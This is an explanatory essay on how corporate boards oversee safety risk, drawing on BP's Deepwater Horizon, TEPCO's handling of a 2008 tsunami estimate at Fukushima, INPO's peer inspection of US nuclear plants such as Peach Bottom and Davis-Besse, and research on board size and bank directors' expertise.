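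The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later published advice for offshore companies, *CSB Best Practice Guidance for Corporate Boards of Directors and Executives*. It recommends that at least one director have training and experience in process safety, that one director lead on the subject, and that the board receive monthly briefings and leading indicators as well as injury figures. The guidance is voluntary. The investigators had wanted the offshore safety regulator to issue it, but the regulator said it lacked the legal authority.

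BP's directors can reasonably argue that no board could have caught decisions made on one rig. The national commission found that at least three companies made misjudgments: BP, Transocean and Halliburton, which cemented the well. ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation* reports that no regulation specified even the basic procedure for a crucial pressure test of the cement. Directors in London could not have known that people on the rig would misread that test. The accident investigators agreed that boards should not try to manage such details.

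But much of the risk came from decisions that BP's managers made away from the rig over several years. They left hired rigs out of the studies of major accidents, delayed the stricter contract terms, and gave the vice president in charge of drilling in the Gulf targets for cost but none for process safety. A director did not need to understand cement to ask which of BP's most dangerous operations the new system had yet to reach, and an honest answer would have included nearly every rig BP used in the Gulf.

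Distance from the work does not fully explain such failures either. The Pike River Coal Company in New Zealand had only one mine, which exploded in November 2010. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's summary of the official inquiry, none of the company's directors had experience of underground coal mining. The company board's safety committee had not met for 13 months, although its rules required a meeting at least every six months. The directors did not know about an insurance survey that had warned of a methane explosion.

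It is harder to say whether better questions would have saved the Deepwater Horizon. If BP had studied the rig's risks together with Transocean, it might have seen a 2009 review in which Transocean advised crews to treat every sign of a kick as real and to close the well quickly. That advice was very relevant to a crew that had reacted slowly in March. But BP would have had only a few months to make it part of the crew's training and habits, and the violations at Texas City show how slowly BP's reforms could take hold even where directors were paying attention. The board could probably have made a blowout less likely, especially if it had pressed for the new system to cover hired rigs from 2008, but it could not have ruled one out.

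## Tokyo Electric and Fukushima: technical knowledge without independence

BP's outside directors knew little about process safety. By contrast, most directors of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, were managers at the company, and several ran its nuclear division. Despite its board's expertise, TEPCO took no concrete precautions after receiving an estimate in 2008 that a tsunami could flood the plant. It asked for more research instead. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

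### Eighteen insiders out of twenty

According to TEPCO's *Annual Report 2010* (2010), the board had 20 directors in June 2010, about twice as many as a typical large American board. Until 2004 it had 32. Only two of the 20 were outsiders. The chairman, the president and all six executive vice presidents had joined TEPCO between 1963 and 1974, so each had been there for at least 36 years.

Three directors were responsible for nuclear power: Sakae Muto, who headed the division, and two deputies. Other directors ran the electricity network, fuel supply, thermal power and engineering. The chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had risen through corporate planning, and the president, Masataka Shimizu, through purchasing.

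Together, the directors knew a great deal about making and selling electricity, but it is less clear that any of them could judge a forecast by earthquake scientists. A government-appointed Investigation Committee later observed that protection against tsunamis requires experts from several fields, each with its own culture, to work together. Even this board may have been technically narrow on tsunamis, the most important danger it had to assess.

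The board met about once a month. A Managing Directors Meeting, held about once a week, handled the main management issues, including those due to go to the board. Internal auditors reported their main findings to that meeting, whereas under the three lines of defence model they would also report to the board.

TEPCO did have some outside scrutiny. Four of its seven statutory auditors, who under Japanese law check directors' conduct but do not vote with them, came from outside the company. A panel of lawyers, academics and other outsiders also audited quality and safety in the nuclear division. But all these people depended heavily on what managers showed them.

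### From a forecast to a postponed decision

When TEPCO designed the plant, Japan had no guideline on tsunamis. TEPCO said in 2011 that it had chosen a design tsunami height of 3.1 metres, based on the highest level measured after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, a professional body, published a standard method for calculating tsunami heights, and TEPCO raised its figure to 5.7 metres and later to 6.1. The method started from past tsunamis that had left reliable traces, so it excluded prehistoric ones.

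In July 2002 a government committee of earthquake researchers published its Long-Term Assessment of the Japan Trench, an undersea fault zone off Japan's east coast. An earthquake at the trench's northern end had caused a destructive tsunami in 1896. The committee concluded that a similar earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. It put the chance of one somewhere in the zone within 30 years at about 20%, according to a 2022 ruling by Japan's Supreme Court (*Judgments of the Supreme Court*).

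In September 2006 regulators told nuclear operators to reassess the earthquake safety of their existing plants. TEPCO asked an affiliated company to work out what the Long-Term Assessment implied for Fukushima Daiichi. Around April 2008 the company reported that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the south-eastern edge of the site and leave water about 2.6 metres deep beside one of the reactor buildings. Another calculation that year, based on research into the tsunami of 869, gave a height of more than 9 metres.

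| | Metres above sea level |
|---|---|
| Original design height | 3.1 |
| Level of the seawater pumps | 4 |
| Design height after 2002 | 5.7, later 6.1 |
| Estimate based on the tsunami of 869 | more than 9 |
| Ground under reactors 1 to 4 | 10 |
| Highest point of the 2008 estimate | 15.7 |
| Water near the main buildings in 2011 | up to about 15.5 |

Staff reported the 15.7-metre figure to Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, in June 2008. TEPCO had begun to study defences against a tsunami of that size. In July, Muto decided to refer the matter to the civil engineers' society, and the company dropped the study, as The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) describes.

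According to the press report *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), Ichiro Takekuro, the executive vice president in charge of nuclear plants, had also learned of the estimate by June 2010, but the board of directors did not discuss it. Anti-nuclear campaigners maintain in CNIC's *News Watch* that an executive committee had already approved protective measures, which the executives then delayed and rejected. If so, people well beyond the nuclear division knew of the danger.

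Muto had become a managing director in June 2008, with a seat on the board, so at least one board member knew about the estimate. But he helped to run the plants. To raise it, he would have had to tell his colleagues that the company needed expensive new defences, and perhaps explain why the reactors could safely keep running without them. The two outside directors had no such reason to hesitate, but there is no sign that anyone told them about the estimate. OpenAI's board had the same problem before the launch of ChatGPT, when its insiders knew about the release but its outside directors did not.

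The civil engineers' society was still considering the question when the earthquake struck, more than two and a half years after Muto's decision. According to a TEPCO timeline (2011), the company explained its tsunami studies to the regulator in March 2011, days before the disaster.

The earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0, the largest ever recorded in Japan. The plant lost its outside electricity supply, and the running reactors shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so it still needed cooling, but the tsunami flooded the emergency generators that powered the cooling systems. Fuel in three reactors overheated, hydrogen exploded, and a large amount of radioactive material escaped.

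According to the Investigation Committee, TEPCO had no manuals, training or stocks of equipment for losing all power at several reactors at once, and workers had to improvise with fire engines to pump water into the reactors. A director could have asked about these preparations without having an opinion on tsunamis, because the plant would have needed the same ones whatever cut off the power.

### A regulator under the company's influence

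The Japanese parliament's own commission on the accident reported in July 2012. It called TEPCO's governance "bureaucratic, lacking autonomy and a sense of responsibility", according to the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), an independent inquiry into the decade after the disaster. The parliamentary commission also denounced a "manipulative management culture" at TEPCO, which worked very closely with its regulators and had great influence over them.

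Directors tend to take comfort from a regulator's approval, as SVB's managers did from the bank's satisfactory ratings. But approval should reassure them much less when the company has helped to shape the regulator's opinion. Japan's regulators also left large gaps. From 1992 they encouraged operators to prepare for severe accidents, but the preparations were voluntary and covered only accidents that began inside the plant, such as those caused by mechanical faults or human error.

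A TEPCO spokesman denied press reports that the regulator had instructed the company to prepare for a larger tsunami, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. If the spokesman was right, TEPCO did not defy an order, but the regulator also put no real pressure on the company to act.

The Investigation Committee also noted that people may resist a safety improvement because they see it as an admission that the old arrangements were inadequate. TEPCO's directors probably felt this pressure more than outsiders would have, because many of them had spent decades running or approving those arrangements. In October 2012 the company acknowledged for the first time that it could have avoided the crisis and had known that it needed to improve safety (The Christian Science Monitor, *Why Tokyo Electric Power didn't act on safety issues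 before tsunami*, 2012).

### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO's leaders broke the law, and the rulings now favour the executives.

Prosecutors decided not to charge anyone. A review panel twice voted to overrule them, which forced a trial of Katsumata, Muto and Takekuro for professional negligence causing death and injury. The alleged victims included 44 hospital patients who died during the evacuation. In September 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted all three men because it doubted that the Long-Term Assessment was objectively reliable. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, and the Supreme Court confirmed the other two acquittals on March 5, 2025.

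Shareholders had more success at first. In March 2012, after TEPCO's statutory auditors did not sue, 48 shareholders sued five former executives on the company's behalf. On July 13, 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered Katsumata, Shimizu, Muto and Takekuro to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen, then worth roughly $95 billion. It cleared the fifth, Akio Komori, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tokyo court orders former Tepco officials to pay damages for Fukushima disaster*.

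Judge Yoshihide Asakura found that the executives "fundamentally lacked safety awareness and a sense of responsibility". He considered the Long-Term Assessment scientifically reliable because leading researchers had compiled it, and held that nuclear operators must guard against even a remote chance of an accident. He also concluded that TEPCO could have prevented the disaster by making its buildings watertight, as ABC News' *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (2022) reported.

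The Tokyo High Court reversed that order on June 6, 2025. Judge Toshikazu Kino found that executives could not have foreseen a tsunami as large as the one that hit the plant, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The court also held that the long-term forecasts were not "pressing data" that required immediate precautions. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The High Court's decision was still the latest ruling in the case in March 2026, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026).

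The District Court had held the executives to a stricter duty of care than compliance with the law, because a nuclear accident could do so much damage. *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, published by USALI, an American institute that studies Asian law, notes that Japanese courts already expect bank directors to meet a standard suited to their industry. It also mentions a parallel with *Marchand*, the Blue Bell ruling on directors' duty to monitor food safety.

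Goto (2024) examines when courts should limit the business judgment rule for companies that can do great harm to outsiders. Goto warns that directors could avoid sensible risks if courts weaken the rule while imposing enormous damages that directors' insurance does not cover. The worry is reasonable, especially since four individuals could never have paid 13.3 trillion yen. A much smaller penalty would probably have deterred other directors just as well.

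### How certain a warning has to be

TEPCO had serious reasons for doubting the 15.7-metre estimate. The company knew of no comparable tsunami from the trench off Fukushima. Its affiliate had produced the estimate by assuming the 1896 earthquake had struck about 200 kilometres further south, so TEPCO regarded the result as hypothetical. Researchers had also not yet settled where the tsunami of 869 started, which weakened the other estimate.

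The Investigation Committee thought TEPCO should have acted despite these doubts. It pointed out that written records cover only a few tsunamis, so the lack of a precedent off Fukushima was weak evidence of safety. It also stressed that one large tsunami could disable many safety systems at once.

A rough calculation shows why even sceptical directors should have taken the warning seriously. The chance of an earthquake was 20% over 30 years. If only one in four such earthquakes would happen close enough to flood the plant, and the directors gave the researchers' theory only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the chance of a flood was 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.5% over 30 years. If a flood would cost 13.3 trillion yen, the sum the District Court later awarded, the expected loss was about 67 billion yen, or nearly half a billion dollars. That amount would have paid for many watertight doors. The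 cost of the accident is known only with hindsight, but anyone in 2008 would have expected a meltdown to be expensive.

The calculation assumes that the precautions would have worked. The executives' best support on that point is a Supreme Court of Japan ruling in a different case, issued in June 2022, a month before Asakura's decision. The court ruled that the state did not have to compensate evacuees for failing to make TEPCO act. The majority reasoned that, if ordered to act, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall, the usual remedy at the time, designed to fit the 2008 estimate.

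A wall designed from the 2008 estimate would probably have failed to stop the 2011 tsunami. The estimate showed water coming over the south-eastern side of the site, but the real tsunami also came in from the east. The earthquake was far larger than the researchers had forecast, and the water near the main buildings was about twice as deep as estimated. The estimate's highest point almost matches the height the water reached in 2011, which makes the estimate look more accurate than it was.

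One justice, Hiroyuki Kanno, added that experts had not regarded watertight buildings as a reliable defence before the accident. But he thought TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow" to check the assessment and consider protection. He said an operator could have suspended its reactors until a seawall was ready. Another justice, Mamoru Miura, dissented.

Asakura took a more favourable view of watertight buildings, but the two courts were answering somewhat different questions. The Supreme Court asked what TEPCO would probably have done under a government order, whereas Asakura asked what its executives could have done to prevent the disaster. Usual industry practice matters a great deal to the first question, but it should matter less to people who were responsible for one plant and had an estimate that water would surround its reactor buildings.

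Muto's request for more research was reasonable, but taking no precautions in the meantime is much harder to defend. A board could have approved the research with a firm deadline and asked what would protect the generators until then, without having to decide whether the earthquake researchers were right.

Independent directors might have insisted on this, but two outsiders among 20 could not have forced a decision. They might also have accepted Muto's explanation, since referring the matter to the country's civil engineers sounds responsible to someone who knows little about the subject. TEPCO's experience is strong evidence that insiders' expertise is not enough, but weaker evidence that more outsiders would have prevented the accident.

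### Outside experts after the accident

On September 11, 2012, TEPCO set up the Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee, a group of outside experts to advise its board. The chair, Dale Klein, had led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The members included Masafumi Sakurai, a former prosecutor who had served on the parliamentary commission, and Kenichi Ohmae, who ran a business training company, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco launches reformation*. Barbara Judge, a former chair of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, also attended the first meeting, in October.

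The new committee could give directors an opinion on nuclear safety from outside the nuclear division. Klein was also willing to criticise the company in public. NucNet's *Committee criticises Tepco on safety reforms and communications* reported his complaint that TEPCO's poor communication diminished the hard work many people were doing for the company.

The committee later found that TEPCO had made significant progress towards a stronger safety culture, according to World Nuclear News' *Advisory committee reports on Tepco's self-assessment*. It based this finding on a review of the company's own assessment, a weaker check than the peer inspections of American reactors, in which outsiders examine the plant themselves.

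TEPCO also raised the share of outsiders on its board from 10% before the accident to 46%. Its *ESG Data 2025* (2025) lists 13 directors, six of them outsiders, and all six counted as independent by March 2025.

On August 27, 2026, TEPCO's board voted to disband the monitoring committee from September 30. TEPCO's *Disbandment of the Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee* (2026) justifies the decision on the grounds that the committee had fulfilled its role. The committee may well have done so after 14 years, and the outside directors can now do some of the same work. But the timing is awkward, because TEPCO has been preparing to run reactors again and loaded fuel into one at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in June 2025. The directors could dissolve the committee by a simple vote because it was only an advisory body to their own board.

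## American nuclear operators: inspectors who report to the top of the company

An American nuclear operator cannot get rid of its outside experts as easily as TEPCO did, because they come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and a company that left INPO might lose its insurance. INPO is a nonprofit that the operators created and pay for. It sends people who know how to run reactors into every nuclear plant in the country and reports their findings to the operator's chief executive. A utility's directors may know very little about reactors, but INPO can give them an expert opinion that the company's nuclear managers did not write, provided the chief executive passes it on.

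### Inspectors from other companies

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for stricter regulation and told the industry to set and police its own standards. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. It found that a team of about 20 people inspected each nuclear site every two years. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data, two weeks at the plant and up to two more on its conclusions. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those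 they inspected.

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines a 5 as performance at which the safety margin is "substantially reduced". INPO tells the chief executive the grade in private, often adding impressions too subjective for the written report. According to the oil spill commission, only chief executives and site managers learn the grades from INPO. Other directors therefore depend on the chief executive to tell them the grade, although INPO's rules let it approach a company's board if managers will not deal with a serious problem.

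### Peers and premiums

Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives and tells them every site's grade. There were 26 chief executives when the oil spill commission looked. About 40% of sites had a 1, the best grade, slightly more had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Bank supervisors also grade banks, but they do not read out the results to rival chief executives. Hearing the other sites' grades is useful to an executive without nuclear training, who may not be able to judge a report on valve maintenance but will understand that most other companies are doing better.

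Insurance also gives operators a financial reason to satisfy INPO. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' mutual insurer, can read INPO's assessments and charges lower premiums at sites with top grades. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would replace INPO's oversight, and the insurer would quickly consider ending its coverage. INPO needs this help because it has no legal authority over utilities, as *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by the congressional audit office GAO, found. INPO's own last resort is to suspend a member, which it had never done by 2007.

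### Peach Bottom: warnings that stopped at the chief executive

On March 31, 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. It acted on a tip that control-room operators were sleeping on the night shift, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. Witnesses later told the company about video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

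The best record of what came before is a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board in January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president and chief operating officer, forwarded the letter and its attachments to the NRC, so INPO's normally confidential warnings are public in this case.

INPO's inspectors had found declining performance in December 1984. They told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that supervisors were unwilling to enforce standards, and that the plant's managers thought headquarters might overrule them if they tried. A year later the inspectors listed 431 deficiencies, and INPO gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. Of the 44 plants it had inspected since the previous visit, only three others had received that grade.

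Philadelphia Electric's managers studied the findings closely before meeting the inspectors in January 1986. They successfully challenged four or five points, and the meeting then focused on those. Pate wrote to Everett that the company was using its knowledge to defend the status quo. Everett replied that Pate had misread the managers' response and that improving the plant was the highest priority. The exchange shows how experts can weaken oversight by using their technical knowledge to defend their own record.

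The NRC also gave warnings. In June 1986 it proposed a $200,000 penalty for operators' errors, and its most senior official wrote to Everett. In November its chairman met Everett privately, and INPO improved the plant's grade from 5 to 4. The NRC later found that operators had been sleeping on duty for at least five months before the shutdown, so this had probably begun by about the time the grade improved.

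The oil spill commission credited INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate's letter suggests that it was mostly due to six engineers whom the company had brought in from General Electric and placed on the shifts in late 1986 to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to managers without result, then went to the NRC. Pate's list of INPO's warnings before the shutdown includes poor supervision and lax conduct but not sleeping. INPO had understood the underlying weakness well, but the plant knew when INPO's inspectors were coming, and operators presumably stayed awake for them.

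INPO sent all of its early warnings to Everett, who also chaired the board, and Austin. Pate's chronology records no contact with the outside directors until August 28, 1987, five months after the shutdown, when a special committee of the board asked him for a briefing. For more than two and a half years, INPO's reports to the top of the company had gone to the two people whose leadership was in question.

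### What the directors heard at last

Pate told the committee that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. The company's recovery plan put most of the blame on the plant and required operators to undergo psychological assessments. Pate said operators would surely ask why the managers above them did not need assessments too. He thought the plan might well satisfy the NRC but that any improvements were unlikely to last.

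Two conversations in September show why directors needed to hear from experts directly. On September 10, Austin told Pate that the company's outside consultants had found that the problems were unique to Peach Bottom and did not come from headquarters. The next day the consultants' own president told Pate that they did, and that he had clearly told Everett and Austin so some weeks earlier. Pate did not accuse anyone of dishonesty, but a director who relied on Austin's summary would have heard the opposite of what the consultants' president believed.

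In his letter of January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He held headquarters responsible, noting that the plant manager and shift supervisors had lost their posts but that apparently nobody at headquarters had. He asked that every director receive a copy, and separately asked Everett to share the letter with the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. This circulation probably mattered as much as the criticism, because the directors could no longer ignore the letter without other powerful people knowing they had received it.

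Austin sent the letter to the NRC on January 29 with a note saying that it raised "no new substantive issues". He left within weeks. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, dates his resignation to February 3, after INPO's criticism became public. The company called his departure a retirement in a press release that Paquette (1988) sent to the NRC. On March 7 the board elected Joseph Paquette to replace Austin as president. Paquette had left the company for another utility two years earlier. The board also put Corbin McNeill, a former commander of the Navy's nuclear power school, in charge of nuclear operations. Everett announced that he would retire in April, though he stayed on the board as chair of its executive committee.

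The directors might have replaced both men anyway, since the NRC's chairman had publicly rebuked the company's executives in September and the idle plant was costing a lot of money. The shutdown had cost about $250 million by the time the NRC approved a restart in April 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Still, Pate had given the directors a dated list of warnings and a plain statement of who was responsible, which they could use without knowing how to run a reactor.

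### Safety review boards

Many American operators also have their own panel, often called a nuclear safety review board, which is separate from the board of directors. It usually consists of senior managers and specialists from outside the company, who meet several times a year to question the people running the plant and advise executives. Its members can follow one plant for years, whereas an INPO team leaves after two weeks. But the operator chooses them, and they can only give advice.

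Philadelphia Electric already had such a panel when the NRC shut the plant. In its recovery plans, the company proposed to appoint senior outsiders to the panel and to hire outside experts to advise a new nuclear committee of its directors. The second proposal was more useful for oversight because experts who advise directors can tell them when managers' reports are wrong, as L. Duane Wilson could at BP. A panel that advises executives may leave the board no better informed.

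In August 1987 INPO's Pate recommended a permanent outside oversight body, which he said many other utilities had. But by January he was complaining that the company had planned too many checks, including quality inspectors on every shift. He feared that employees would think top management did not trust the people running the plant, and that those people would feel less responsible for it. His concern was reasonable, but his example was awkward because it involved the outsiders who had exposed the operators. These were the General Electric engineers, and he thought that resentment of them had probably made the operators behave worse.

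### Davis-Besse: a hole that the inspectors missed

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked tube that passed through the lid of the reactor vessel. Next to it they found a large cavity in the steel, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Cooling water, which contains boric acid in this kind of reactor, had leaked through the crack and eaten through the thick steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back water at very high pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water quickly and depended on its emergency systems.

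The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, was a member of INPO, like every other American nuclear operator. INPO wrote in 2007 that no plant had received a 5, its lowest grade, for over a decade, so Davis-Besse cannot have received one in the years before or after the discovery. The NRC missed the cavity too. The campaign group Nuclear Information and Resource Service criticised the NRC for dropping a planned order to shut the plant for an inspection.

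It is unclear what, if anything, FirstEnergy's directors knew about the corrosion before workers found it. The main federal reviews concentrated on the regulator, with an NRC task force set up to examine the agency's own procedures and GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004) covering its handling of the plant. Davis-Besse is strong evidence that peer inspection can miss a serious danger, but it reveals little about how a board would have responded to a clear warning.

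INPO called the incident a "defining moment" for the industry. It told every plant to discuss the case with its managers and supervisors, to assess its own respect for safety, and to resolve any abnormal signs that nobody could readily explain. The last instruction suggests people at Davis-Besse had become used to such signs. In 2003 INPO began sending specialists to look for this kind of leak and corrosion, and in 2005 it built its inspection standards around new principles on safety culture.

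The NRC's task force made 51 recommendations, and senior officials endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC also ordered operators to inspect their reactor lids. It reviewed 20 independent assessments of Davis-Besse and was not satisfied that FirstEnergy had fixed its organisational problems until 2009, seven years after the discovery.

### Did INPO make plants safer?

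American plants run better than they used to. INPO reported that a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output in the early 1980s and more than 91% by 2007. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about six a year per plant to none at most plants. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates fell to about a seventh of their former levels.

These figures are weaker evidence about the risk of a meltdown. A plant's output mostly reflects reliability, and workers' accident rates are the kind of measure that misled BP. The fall in emergency shutdowns is more persuasive, because each shutdown begins with something going wrong in a running reactor.

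The absence of another meltdown is weak evidence of how safe American reactors were. About 100 reactors ran for the 30 years after Three Mile Island, or roughly 3,000 reactor-years. If each reactor had a one-in-1,000 chance of a meltdown every year, the country would have had only a 5% chance of avoiding one, so the true risk was probably lower. But the chance of avoiding a meltdown would have been 74% at a yearly risk of one in 10,000 and 97% at one in 100,000, so safety could easily have improved tenfold without changing the accident record.

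It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO. All the operators joined, so there are no American plants outside INPO to compare them with. The government tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island, and operators also had a strong commercial reason to keep their reactors running. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gave the utilities' own staff most of the credit. INPO probably still helped a good deal, since it spread lessons between companies and gave chief executives a reason to care about them.

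INPO's secrecy makes this harder to settle, because outsiders cannot check whether plants with poor grades went on to have more serious problems. But managers may be franker with inspectors who will not publish what they hear, and other companies can learn from a mistake without knowing who made it. INPO could make this check possible without losing much candour if it published grades after, say, 20 years.

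The operators may also go easy on one another. In 2007 INPO's board consisted of 14 executives from the companies it inspects, and many of its inspectors would later return to jobs at those companies. The share of plants rated 1 or 2 has stayed fairly constant. INPO says this is because its standards rose as the plants improved. That may be true, but the figures would look the same if inspectors had grown reluctant to give bad grades. Pate's letter shows that INPO could be very harsh, though the plant was already a national scandal when he wrote it.

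### Why operators accepted it

Companies do not usually let their peers inspect them and then discuss the results in front of the whole industry. Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* is the best-known study of INPO, found that self-regulation had been surprisingly successful. The main reason was that, after Three Mile Island, operators believed another accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them. American liability law strengthened this fear through what the blogger Devanney calls a "suicide pact", which makes the operators share the cost of compensating victims.

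Other conditions helped. There were only a few dozen operators, with similar reactors, and they hardly competed for customers for most of INPO's early years. Members promise not to use what they learn through INPO for commercial advantage. INPO also stays out of lobbying, unlike the American Petroleum Institute, which both lobbied for oil companies and wrote their safety standards. The oil spill commission found that the institute had increasingly settled for standards that almost every company could already meet.

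INPO was also backed by a regulator, the NRC, that could close a plant. Peach Bottom received a grade of 5 from INPO in January 1986 but stayed open for another 14 months, until the NRC ordered it to close. By 2011, according to the oil spill commission, a grade of 5 led to a shutdown.

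## What studies of many companies show about board size and expertise

Most of the boards described so far oversaw a disaster. Finance researchers have compared boards across hundreds or thousands of companies, most of which had no disaster. They find directors' knowledge harder to measure than board size. They mostly judge boards by share prices, profits and, at banks, losses.

### Small boards and company value

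Many of these studies use Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets in its accounts. If a company's assets are listed at $10 billion and investors value the whole company, including its debts, at $12 billion, its Q is 1.2. A high Q suggests investors think managers are using the assets well.

Yermack (1996), in *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*, compared 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991 and found that those with smaller boards had a higher Q, even after he allowed for company size, industry and growth prospects. An earlier working paper, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, covered 792 companies and found that Q fell as boards grew from four directors to ten and then levelled off.

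The usual explanation is that a large group takes longer to decide, and each member can leave the awkward questions to someone else. But large boards also bring more knowledge, which some companies need more than others. *Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2007) found that Q fell with board size at simple companies but rose with it at complex ones, mainly because of the number of outside directors. It also found some evidence that, at companies that spend heavily on research, Q rose with the share of insiders on the board, presumably because insiders understand the research better.

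The kind of complexity seems to matter too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (2025) describes a study by Loughran, McDonald and Yang, who used more than 75,000 annual observations of American companies from 1995 to 2022. They measured complexity by counting how often 53 words, such as "lawsuit" and "derivatives", appeared in annual reports. On average, companies with larger boards had a lower Q. Larger boards were associated with a higher Q when the complexity was in accounting, hedging or the company's structure, and with a lower Q when it was in finance. The researchers think financial complexity calls for close monitoring by a few people more than for broad advice. Counting words is a rough method, since a company with cautious lawyers may mention lawsuits more often than a company that faces more of them.

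Research on banks is harder to reconcile. Adams and Mehran (2008), in *Corporate Performance, Board Structure, and Their Determinants in the Banking Industry*, followed 35 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1986 to 1999. Their boards had 18 directors on average, and banks with larger boards had a higher Q. By their estimate, doubling a board from 9 to 18 went with a rise in Q of about 0.013, or some $540 million for the average bank in the sample, which had $41 billion in assets. Nine more part-time directors seem unlikely to account for all of that, so something else may explain part of it.

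Ross (2013), in *Does Board Structure in Banks Really Affect Their Performance?*, summarises a study of the 300 largest listed American bank holding companies. Those with larger and more independent boards performed worse, although board structure did not seem to matter at the biggest banks.

Adams and Mehran found that, as banks grew more complex, performance improved when more of the parent company's directors also sat on the boards of its subsidiaries. These directors would have known part of the business first-hand. Adams and Mehran had expected large boards to be most useful at the most complex banks, but did not find this. These results suggest that what extra directors know about the company matters more than how many there are.

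These studies don't establish how small a board can safely be. The smallest board in Adams and Mehran's sample had eight members. Privately held Danish companies often have much smaller boards, and among those with three to five directors, board size made no difference.

### Companies choose their own directors

Companies choose their own boards, which weakens all these comparisons. Suppose that ten companies run into trouble and each responds by adding two experienced outsiders. Two years later, their shares still lag behind those of healthier companies. A researcher would then find that larger boards are associated with lower value, even if the new directors had helped all ten companies.

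How directors are chosen can also make good boards look more useful than they are. A chief executive who wants to take large risks has a reason to favour directors who will not examine those risks. Weak boards and heavy losses would then occur together even if boards had no influence over their banks.

Researchers cannot assign directors at random, so they compare companies of similar size and industry, or the same company at different times. These comparisons help, but they cannot account for things nobody recorded, such as how much a chief executive likes risk. A better method is to find something that changes a board but has no other connection with the company's prospects. Adams and Mehran tried using the supply of flights to nearby airports, presumably because easy travel helps a bank recruit directors, but the link between flights and board size was too weak to give a firm answer.

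### Financial experts on bank boards

Banks are the best place to study directors' expertise, because researchers can identify which directors have worked in finance, and the 2007–2008 financial crisis tested many banks at once.

In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, Hau and Thum (2009) looked up the careers of 593 people on the supervisory boards of Germany's 29 largest banks. A German supervisory board appoints and oversees the executives, who sit on a separate board. Hau and Thum scored each supervisory board member on 14 yes-or-no questions about education, management experience and finance experience, such as whether the person had ever worked in a bank. They then compared the scores with the losses that 25 of the banks reported between the start of 2007 and September 2008.

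Thirteen of the 29 banks were majority state-owned, and politicians and officials held many of their board seats. Among board members who represented the owners, 37% at private banks had worked in a bank, compared with 14% at state banks. At private banks, 21% had experience of American financial markets, where much of the trouble started, compared with 3% at state banks. Relative to their size, the state banks lost about three times as much as the private ones.

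Across the 25 banks, losses were lower where boards had more finance experience. Hau and Thum calculated that losses relative to assets were 46% lower when boards' finance experience was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between banks. They measured losses on a logarithmic scale, and an exact conversion gives about 37%, which is still a large difference. Education and management experience had no statistically significant link with losses.

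The sample has only 25 banks, and those with inexperienced boards were mostly state-owned. Hau and Thum used state ownership and the number of politicians on the board to isolate differences in expertise that the chief executive had not caused, because a chief executive controls neither. This method assumes that state ownership increased losses only through the board. But state banks may also have taken more risk because they lacked a good line of business, as some observers argued at the time. Hau and Thum think weak boards may explain that too, but their sample is too small to separate bad oversight from other effects of state ownership.

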